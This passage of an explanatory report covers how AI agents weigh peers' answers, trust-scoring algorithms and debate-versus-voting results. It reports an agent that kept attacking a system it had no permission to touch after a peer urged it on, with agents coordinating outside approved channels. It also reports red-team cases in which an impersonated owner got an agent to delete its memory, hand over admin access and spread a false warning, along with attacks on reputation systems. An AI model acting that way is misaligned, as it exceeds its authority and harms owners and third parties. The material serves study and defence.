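Instead of changing the prompt, an operator could let agents revise their answers freely and then block the harmful revisions. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows that this is difficult because a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A filter must therefore recognise which first answers were right, and it can't do this better than the model's signals of its own correctness allow.

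In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers gave the reverse explanation, and the model switched to it. A filter could block that switch only if it had information about which way the heat moves, or could detect that the model already had that information.

Hu measures this self-knowledge with AUROC, the probability that a signal, such as the model's confidence, ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1. The models in the main tests scored between 0.64 and 0.89. The table shows what a well-adjusted filter could do at different scores, based on a formula from the paper that assumes the signal follows bell curves of equal width.

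| AUROC | Harmful revisions blocked | Useful revisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.89 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.96 | 89% | 11% |

The words "no brake" in the title are therefore too strong for the best scores, where a filter would remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. At the lowest scores, a filter would hardly be worth having. A filter based on confidence caught about 95 per cent of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the useful ones. The models' written reasons for changing their answers were no help in telling harmful revisions from useful ones, with a score of 0.46.

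Hu also altered the models' internal numbers along the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Moderate changes made harmful and useful revisions rise and fall together. At the strongest setting, however, harmful revisions by Qwen2.5 3B fell from 96 to 33 per cent of cases and useful ones from 98 to 68 per cent. Hu doesn't consider this a usable way to curb harmful revisions because the model lost so many useful ones. The model didn't follow good peers more often, but its ability to tell good peers from bad, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable effect.

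A filter's errors matter more in a group whose members mostly start out wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, such groups ended with the right answer in at most 32 per cent of cases, compared with at least 71 per cent for groups that started out mostly right. In a simulation of the hardest questions, Hu found that filters would need a score of about 0.96 to prevent nearly all cases in which a group confidently agrees on a wrong answer, and that 41 per cent of these cases remained at a score of 0.89.

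These limits apply when peers give answers without evidence and have no track record or known interests, as in Hu's experiments and the table of instructions above. A listener can then compare the answers only with what it already knows. The listener in the scout experiment had more information, so its trade-off between resistance and receptivity may be different.

### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

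Agents don't always use the evidence they have. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected made-up statistics when examining them in isolation, but accepted them when summarising several sources that disagreed. Sometimes a model identified the fabrication while reasoning but still endorsed the source.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when agents had to act. They asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best second-hand offer without falling for a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, the models succeeded in 67 to 74 per cent of tasks on average. When a second model advised them at every step, helpful advice raised success by about 20 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it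 by about 41.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate each piece of advice from −1 (would defeat the task) to 1 (would best advance it). On average, every model rated the malicious advice below zero and the helpful advice above it. The models could largely tell the two apart, but didn't act on the difference unless something made them.

Robinson and colleagues therefore added a program that turns these ratings into a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, then compares it with the agent's own ability to decide whether to follow the advice. With the program, agents given malicious advice performed about as well as they did without advice, and agents given helpful advice kept most of its benefit. This is the clearest example so far of a large gain in resistance to bad advice with little loss of receptivity to good advice. But the experiment had only 24 tasks, and an adviser was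 either helpful or malicious throughout a task, which makes it easier to judge than a scout that lies only some of the time.

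## Methods for scoring trust between agents

The program that Robinson and colleagues added to their agents computed a trust score, which estimates how likely a source is to be right or honest and is updated from experience. Most methods for computing these scores are older than language models. They come from statistics, online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, and developers are now adapting them to agents.

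### One answer and five answers

In the simplest case, the agent already knows how reliable a source is. Suppose a source is right 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true. It is then three times as likely to answer yes when yes is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, an agent that hears a yes from a source with reliability p should update its odds like this:

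new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

An agent that starts with even odds on a claim, and hears it from a source that is right 75 per cent of the time, ends up at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time would give 9 to 1, as much as two independent 75 per cent sources that agree. A source that is right half the time would leave the odds unchanged.

If five 75 per cent sources all answer yes, the odds depend on how they reached their answers.

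| How the other four sources answered | Odds for yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Each copied the first half the time | 11.5 to 1 | 92% |
| All copied the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The first row is five 3s multiplied together. In the last row, the four copies add nothing. In the middle row, each of the four extra answers multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so even occasional copying removes most of their value.

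DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, used the term persuasion bias for the failure to account for repetition in what one hears. An agent with this bias would treat the last row as if it were the first, and be 99.6 per cent sure of something that is wrong a quarter of the time. If it tells a peer its view and later hears it back, it may also count its own evidence twice and move its odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1.

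In a cascade, counting each agent's choice as a separate test greatly overstates the evidence. The herd in the earlier software example relied on only two tests, each 70 per cent accurate, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1. An observer who counted the 101 agents' choices as 101 separate tests would calculate odds of more than 10^37 to 1.

DeMarzo and colleagues show that persuasion bias gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies, because others hear their views by more routes. *Popular opinion not always so popular* (University of Michigan, 2008) describes research by Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz, who found that hearing one person repeat an opinion often enough influenced people nearly as much as hearing it from several people. An agent can correct for repetition only if it knows the original source of each answer.

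### Learning from a record

Usually an agent doesn't know a source's reliability and has to estimate it from past reports. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple formula for this. If r of a source's reports turned out right and s turned out wrong, the expected chance that its next report is right is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A source's trust score can be calculated by adding 1 to its number of confirmed reports and dividing by its total number of reports plus 2. A source with eight confirmed reports and two refuted ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, so its next yes should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 3. The formula assumes that every reliability is equally likely at the start. A source with no record scores 0.5, and one correct report raises this to only 0.67, whereas the raw success rate would be 100 per cent. The added 1 and 2 matter less as reports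 accumulate. A source with 80 confirmed reports and 20 refuted ones scores 0.79, close to its raw rate of 0.80.

The formula assumes that a source's reliability never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), which a dishonest source can exploit. After 100 correct reports, its score is 0.99. If it then lies every time, its score is still 0.90 after ten lies and doesn't fall below 0.5 until the 101st.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old values of r and s each time a new report comes in. With a factor of 0.9, the same source's score peaks at 0.92 and falls below 0.5 after seven lies. But old lies lose weight just as quickly, so a habitual liar can get back above 0.5 with seven honest reports.

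Forgetting old ratings also can't prevent a source's first lie, which a patient source will save for when it matters most. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, so that a seller could not earn enough trust to sell a painting by honestly selling a hundred trinkets.

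An agent can also earn a good record in one skill and exploit it in another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that score agents separately for each skill and fill gaps with evidence from related skills. A success in a related skill counts for a fraction β of a direct one, and the score is the weighted average of the results. Suppose β is 0.1 and an honest agent has handled 18 of 20 payments correctly, which gives it a score of 0.9. An attacker that has never handled a payment but has one success in a related skill scores (0.1 × 1)/0.1, or 1. The attacker gets the job, and lowering β doesn't help because β cancels out of the attacker's score.

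In Xia and Wang's test, the average difference in ability between the best agent for each task and the one chosen rose from 0 to 0.94 under this attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no direct record limited the damage, though an attacker could still get around the rule with extra effort. Part of the problem is that a plain average gives an agent a perfect score after a single success. If 1 is added to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, as in Jøsang and Ismail's formula, the attacker in the example would score 0.52 and would need 54 related successes to overtake the honest agent.

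### Learning from other agents' ratings

An agent that has never dealt with a source can ask others about it, but must then decide how far to trust their ratings. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) offers a solution for networks in which strangers exchange files. The algorithm weights each member's ratings by that member's own score, which depends on the ratings others give it.

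Suppose agents A, B and C rate one another by the number of good dealings minus bad ones, with negative totals counted as zero. A gives B a 3 and C a 1. B gives A and C equal ratings, and C rates only A. EigenTrust first divides each agent's ratings by their sum, so that nobody gains influence by handing out huge numbers:

- A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C.
- B gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to C.
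- C gives all its trust to A.

All three agents start with the same score. In each round, every agent passes on its whole score in these proportions, and its new score is the total it receives.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Final | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

In the first round, for example, A receives half of B's 0.333 and all of C's, for a total of 0.5. The final scores stay the same from one round to the next. They show only each agent's share of the total trust, so three excellent agents could get the same scores as three mediocre ones.

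Suppose C creates a false identity, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. Trust that reaches them never leaves, so they eventually hold all of it, while A and B have none. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few trusted members in advance and return a fixed share of all trust to them in every round. If A is the trusted member and the share is 20 per cent, C and D together end up with 58 per cent of the trust instead of all of it. Without D, C would have had only 22 per cent.

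In simulations where 40 per cent of the members were malicious and colluded, trust scores cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. The attackers did better when some of them shared only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who shared fakes. They then needed about 400 genuine uploads for every 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed genuine and fake files.

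Kamvar and colleagues also found that trust scores can cause herding. In a network of 20 honest members, they had everyone download from the highest-scoring member that offered a file. One member became the source of nearly everything it could supply, and it was a different member in each run, much as different songs became popular in different Music Lab worlds. Choosing sources at random, with odds proportional to their scores, removed the problem and blocked fake files equally well.

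False identities are harder to deal with. The network sent 10 per cent of downloads to members with no score, to give newcomers a chance. An attacker could take nearly all of these downloads by creating thousands of new identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, but this doesn't work in a network where every honest member is a computer program. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof that no scoring rule can rule out such attacks if it uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all identities alike.

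A system can still make the attack expensive. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, analysed 66 million payments that agents made for online services, worth $6.1 million in total. To rate an unfamiliar service, their method finds other customers of the services a buyer already pays and looks at what else those customers pay for. False customers count only if they spend real money at services the attacker doesn't control.

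Ramji and colleagues calculated the cost of putting a worthless service at the top of the list for all 813 buyers they studied. With their best scoring method, it was $8,259, or 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent. With a standard recommendation method, which counts the customers that services have in common, it was $358. Both methods ranked the service that a buyer tried next in first place about 23 per cent of the time. An attacker could reach the top of the biggest buyer's list for only $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. The accuracy test is also poorly suited to cases where herding is a concern, because it measures whether the ratings predict what buyers choose, not whether the service is good.

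Existing public ratings are much weaker. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a feedback register, and its contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that the register offers none of the guarantees a trust signal needs, partly because nothing ties a review to a real transaction. The standard relies on outside services to filter reviewers, but the paper found that these services used the same feedback.

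### Scoring without an answer key

All these methods assume that somebody eventually finds out whether a report was right or a deal was good. For many questions nobody does, so a system may have to score sources by comparing their answers with one another.

The simplest rule rewards a source when it agrees with another. Suppose two sources are each right 75 per cent of the time, independently, on questions where yes and no are equally likely. If both are honest, they agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A source that reversed its answers would agree with an honest one only 37.5 per cent of the time, so a source scores better by being honest as long as the other is honest. But if both always answered yes, they would agree every time and score higher than two honest sources.

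Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards a source according to how well its report helps predict another source's. A later version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh is easier to calculate. Its score is how often two sources agree on the same question minus how often their answers match on different questions. Two honest sources in the example score 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, while two that always answer yes score 1 − 1 = 0.

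This correction fails when sources make the same mistakes. Suppose several copies of one model always give the same answers and are right 75 per cent of the time. A different model is right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. Any two copies score 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The better model agrees with a copy only 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. The correction catches sources that always answer yes, but it misses the copies because their answers vary from question to question. Learning from these scores would teach the better model to predict the copies' mistakes and repeat them.

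A judge that knows the subject avoids this problem. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, had GPT-4o mini grade a group's final answer from −1 to 1 and estimate each agent's contribution to it. Each agent's credibility then changed like this:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × grade)

A coordinating model combined the agents' answers and gave more weight to those with higher scores. In groups of five small models, three of which were told to mislead the others, using the scores improved accuracy in nearly every comparison. In one arrangement, the accuracy of groups of Llama 3.2 3B agents on school mathematics problems rose from 23 to 43 per cent.

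A plain majority vote did even better on those problems. Most of the agents were trying to mislead, but some of them switched to the right answer during the discussion. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the judge instead, the accuracy of the best groups on the same problems fell by 54 per cent. They acknowledge that if the judge is strong enough, it may be simpler to have it do the task.

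### Agreement despite faulty members

Engineers faced a related problem long before language models, when they needed networks of computers to agree even if some were broken or hostile. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called it the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. If f members may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things, the group needs at least this many members:

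n ≥ 3f + 1

In a group of n members, the f faulty ones might never reply, so the group has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f members. But the silent members might be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies come from faulty members. The remaining n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Four members can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and ten can tolerate three.

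*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues that 2f + 1 agents are enough when models make mistakes but don't try to deceive. This is correct for a simple majority vote with a reliable counter, provided that no more than f agents are wrong at once.

There is little reason to expect copies of one model to fail independently. Suppose ten agents each fail on 10 per cent of questions. If their failures are independent, more than three fail on the same question only 1.3 per cent of the time. If one shared flaw causes all their failures, all ten fail on the same 10 per cent of questions, and a hundred copies would do no better. The theorem's condition that at most f members (here three) are faulty then no longer holds. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore selects checkers by how often they have failed together and requires a mix of models, although models from different companies also share many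 errors.

Groups of language models can also fail to agree when they are well within the bound. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of Qwen3 agents had to settle on a number, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Most attempts failed when a single agent was hostile, usually because the group never reached a decision rather than because it accepted a bad value. Even without a hostile agent, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, and agreement was less likely when the prompt mentioned that one might be present.

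*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restored agreement in fully connected groups by adding a conventional filter around the models. Such filters discard the most extreme values and average the rest. If four agents propose 10, 11, 12 and 500, and one may be faulty, the filter drops 10 and 500 and returns 11.5. But if three of the agents are copies of a model that share an error and propose 500, 505 and 510, the filter drops the fourth agent's correct answer of 11.

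Some systems give more weight to agents that report higher confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that a hostile agent can claim to be certain, and instead has the receiving agent judge how much confidence a message deserves. This method again depends on how well the receiver can judge.

### Identity, memory and provenance

A trust score is useful only if the system can tell that the source is the one that earned it. Jøsang and Ismail assume that members can't change identity. If they could, a liar with a score of 0.08 could register again under a new name and start at 0.5. The system also has to store the record outside the agent's context, because the agent forgets whatever leaves it. To count copied evidence only once, the system needs provenance, a record of where each claim came from and who passed it on.

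Digital signatures solve part of the identity problem. An agent signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a global registry signs an identity card that lists the agent's public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. These credentials could also help against false identities, since a system could count a thousand agents with one owner as one source.

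However, a key doesn't show which model is behind it, so an operator could earn a good record with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. *VET Your Agent* (2025) deals with this by calculating an agent's identifier from a description of its components, including the model, and giving others a way to check the agent's output against that description. But if any change to the description produces a new identifier, an agent also loses its record after an honest upgrade, unless somebody decides how much of the old record should carry over.

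*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) shows what can happen without such safeguards. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner named Chris, and a researcher changed their display name to "Chris". In a channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory and instruction files on request and let the impostor reassign administrator access.

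Later, a researcher used the same trick to give Ash a false warning that a named person was planning violence, and Ash emailed it to its entire mailing list. The recipients saw a warning from an agent they knew, and a valid signature from Ash would have made it look even more credible. A signature proves who sent a message but not whether it is true, so the recipients would also have needed to know who had told Ash.

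These individual cases don't establish a failure rate, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Agents can also protect one another by sharing what they know about a source. An agent called Doug, unprompted, warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira became more careful.

A researcher once emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and told them that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the allegedly stolen account. Mira treated Doug's agreement as "good redundancy", but because both had relied on the same account, their agreement was no stronger evidence than one agent's conclusion. If the account really had been stolen, the thief could have reassured them both.

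## Designs that keep judgements independent

Doug and Mira's agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had checked the story through different channels. Whoever sets up a group of agents can arrange for this kind of independence by deciding what each agent sees, when it sees it, and which agents are in the group.

### Answer first, then look

The simplest design has every agent record an answer before it sees anyone else's. This gives the operator a baseline that peers haven't influenced, with almost no extra work.

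Private answers also preserve disagreement, which is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. After three rounds of debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when they answered separately. An operator who took unanimity as a sign of correctness would be misled nearly seven times as often after a debate.

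Agents may still hold information that they don't reveal in a debate. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that gave a scripted majority's wrong answer still internally represented a fact that led to the right one. This doesn't show that they believed the fact, but asking for their private answers before they saw the majority's might have recorded it.

### Voting against debate

After the agents have answered privately, the operator can count the answers or let the agents debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two methods in *Debate or Vote*, using groups of five agents on seven tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

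| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on private answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate with fewer links, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate with fewer links, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |

Voting did best for both models, but Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting was right 99 per cent of the time and two rounds of debate were right 76 per cent of the time. On the other six tests, Qwen did about equally well with voting and debate, while Llama still did about 2.5 points better with voting.

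Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their model, an agent gives some weight to each possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer. The chance that it answers correctly in the next round is:

p(next) = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

Here a is an agent's weight on the right answer, b is its total weight on the wrong ones, n is the number of answers it reads, and c is how many of those are right. Suppose five agents each have a = 3 and b = 2, so each is right 60 per cent of the time, and each reads all five answers, including its own. On average three of the five are right, which leaves each agent's chance of being right at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 60 per cent. A round with five right answers raises that chance to 80 per cent and a round with none lowers it to 30, but on average these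 changes cancel out, which makes the process a martingale.

The group's vote can still get worse, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to be wrong together. In this example, a vote on the private answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent after one round of debate.

The proof assumes that each agent starts out as accurate, on average, as the agents it hears from, and that agents count every answer equally, however good the reasons for it. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the proof predicts. When Choi and colleagues made Qwen agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, two rounds of debate reached 76.3 per cent. The added conformity improved the debate, but only by bringing its result closer to that of the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided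 Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with another from 2025, which gives conditions under which debate beats voting.

Debate can help when a minority has the right answer and the others recognise it. Suppose a vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a minority has the right answer on 15 of the rest. If debate corrects six of those 15 but changes four of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by two percentage points. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among four agents with a vote on 20 separate answers. Debate raised average accuracy from 71.6 to 74.8 per cent for Qwen3 4B and from 58.2 to 60.1 per cent for OLMo 3 7B. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions about morality, but none of OLMo's did.

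Zhao and colleagues also showed agents correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with the answers removed. The correct reasoning moved the agents further towards the right answer, so they were not just counting answers, which is what the proof assumes. Even so, debate made OLMo groups less accurate on one set of mathematics problems, although they often had a correct minority.

The largest comparison found no advantage for debate over voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine separate answers. Across four tests, debate averaged 84.4 per cent and voting 84.8, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Almost all of debate's benefit over a single agent came from the first exchange of answers, so an operator who wants a debate can probably keep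 it short. Long transcripts had filled some models' contexts and left no room for an answer, which initially made debate seem 1.8 points worse than voting. Other unfavourable results for debate could have the same cause.

Training might make debate more useful. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their confidence and consider one another's. They also started debates with the most varied answers from a larger pool. They report that these methods beat voting on six tests, though they require extra answers and training. Choosing varied answers also discards information, because an answer that most of the pool gave may have no more support in the debate than one that a single agent gave.

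### Control what agents see

A popularity count lets early choices influence later ones, as in the repeat of the Music Lab experiment. An operator can hide the count, or delay it until enough agents have chosen without it. In the earlier software example, the herd settles on the wrong package in about 15.5 per cent of cases. If the first 21 agents choose without seeing one another's choices and everyone after them copies the majority, the herd is wrong in only 2.6 per cent of cases. The drawback is that each of the first 21 agents is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

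Showing each agent the options in its own random order stops them from all favouring whatever is at the top of a shared list. However, without a ranking, agents have to read more to find a good option.

An operator can also have agents pass on evidence instead of verdicts. This matters most when each agent has only part of the evidence, because their private answers can then be independent but almost all wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five Llama agents the same four facts in favour of a wrong candidate. Six further facts together favoured the right candidate, but each agent received only two of them. The table shows how often each method chose the right one of the four candidates.

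| Method | Right choice |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate, with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote on 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

Debate beat voting because it broke up some of the agreement on the wrong candidate, but messages about other questions broke up more of it. Every agent mentioned both of its private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. When Li and colleagues forced agents to disclose all their facts at the start, accuracy rose sharply. Requiring agents to share facts before opinions therefore seems a better remedy than more discussion, though it makes messages longer. If all the agents have read the same evidence, their messages can only help them reason about it.

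Another option is to pass on only a varied selection of messages. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), this method scored from 6.5 points better than a majority vote to 7.4 points worse.

### Protect dissent

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to disagree. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. But real dissent works better. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* gives one reason: people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending. Even a real dissenter who is wrong can free others to say what they think.

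Assigned dissent also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that set a plan against an opposing plan. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to finish.

Assigning an agent to act as critic has had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' tests, a critic helped GPT-4.1 groups but hurt Gemini groups. An agent told to object will object whether or not the group is right, so its objection is poor evidence of a mistake. Agents may also abandon an assigned role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models told to defend a political statement stopped after a single contradicting fact, though models told to criticise one mostly kept criticising it.

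An operator could use agents' privately recorded answers to find an agent that really disagrees with the majority, and have it present its evidence first. This takes little extra work, but it can't help when copies of one model all start with the same mistake.

A group can also ensure that objections are heard without revealing who raised them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system for human groups in which junior members send their objections privately to an AI model, which rephrases them for the group. A similar relay among AI agents could stop them from discounting a message because of its sender's group label. But it would also hide the sender's track record, so the other agents couldn't use a trust score to judge the objection.

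### Mix the members

Different models can make different mistakes, which a vote can outweigh. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote among three models of similar size from different developers scored about two points higher on each of three tests than a vote among five copies of Qwen 32B. Part of that gain could come from the other two models being better at some questions.

Other gains from mixing models are smaller. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama and Qwen agents, their errors became noticeably less correlated, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. In *M3MAD-Bench*, mixed groups occasionally beat the best group of copies of a single model, but not by much.

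Weak members can cancel the benefit of combining independent judgements. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member. Ferreira and colleagues found the same effect in groups with two copies of one model and one of another. When the group had two copies of the weaker model rather than two of the stronger, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 81.4 per cent with voting and from 83.0 to 79.8 per cent with debate.

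Mixed groups can still be worthwhile when no member is clearly the best. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' groups of weak and middling models beat their own best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. Voting produced this gain at least as well as debate did. Across 80 groups of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models.

Giving copies of one model different personas is cheaper, but it can lower accuracy. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, three nearly identical personas lowered group accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tests, and highly varied personas recovered only part of the loss. Some personas were eccentric, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and most of the models were small. Choi and colleagues chose personas to suit the task, such as doctors for medical questions, and found that on those questions debate then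 did slightly better than voting.

### Limit and sanction contact

Fewer links give an early mistake fewer routes through the group, and slower rounds can leave time for an agent to find contrary evidence. Both measures also slow the spread of useful discoveries, and neither is a substitute for private answers. In Choi and colleagues' table, removing links changed the average accuracy of debate by at most about one percentage point, and voting was still more accurate.

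Separation also has to work in practice, and it failed in the Hugging Face attack. One agent hesitated to attack a system it had no permission to touch, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and announces training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, describes these instructions as coming from other agents outside approved channels.

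The announcement gives no results for this training. If it works, it should help with misplaced obedience, but an agent could learn to refuse a peer's orders and still copy the peer's example. The training also won't make agents more sceptical of a wrong answer that comes through an approved channel.

### Institutions for agents

People rely on institutions such as markets, courts and peer review as well as their own judgement. Anthropic's researchers think these institutions work by changing the incentives around communication, without making anyone a better judge of truth. Similar institutions for AI agents could avoid the drawbacks of making each agent more suspicious.

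A market combines what many traders know, and traders who mislead others risk their reputations. Agents can easily change identity, so the penalty for misleading others has to fall on something that lasts, such as a deposit or the operator's own account. A market also needs traders with different information. The betting markets described earlier, made up of copies of one model, did no better than a single agent.

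A court of agents needs a record of what each witness knows and stands to gain, and a rule that a lone witness must be heard. It also needs a judge who doesn't share the witnesses' blind spots, which is hard to arrange if they all run on similar models, and peer review has the same difficulty. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists outside checks, such as running a program's tests, among the conditions under which contact between agents can improve accuracy. A reviewer that can run such a test doesn't have to rely on its own opinion or the author's. Many questions have no such test, and people need courts and reviewers most for these.

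### When agreement is the aim

Independence is useful when a question has a right answer or when agents are searching for something new, but it causes problems when they only need to do the same thing. For example, if ten agents each choose a different but sensible date format, they can leave a shared database unusable.

Agreement can also keep agents from interfering with one another, as they did in the overloaded job queue. Anthropic's researchers caution that how well a forum for agreeing on rules works would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates. Showing agents how many others have chosen each option is a hazard when they are judging evidence, but it would help in such a forum, because the most popular rule is usually the best one to follow.

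Many tasks need both coordination and independent judgement. Agents that search for security flaws can agree on how to report a flaw and who will check it, while each checker still reaches a verdict before reading anyone else's.
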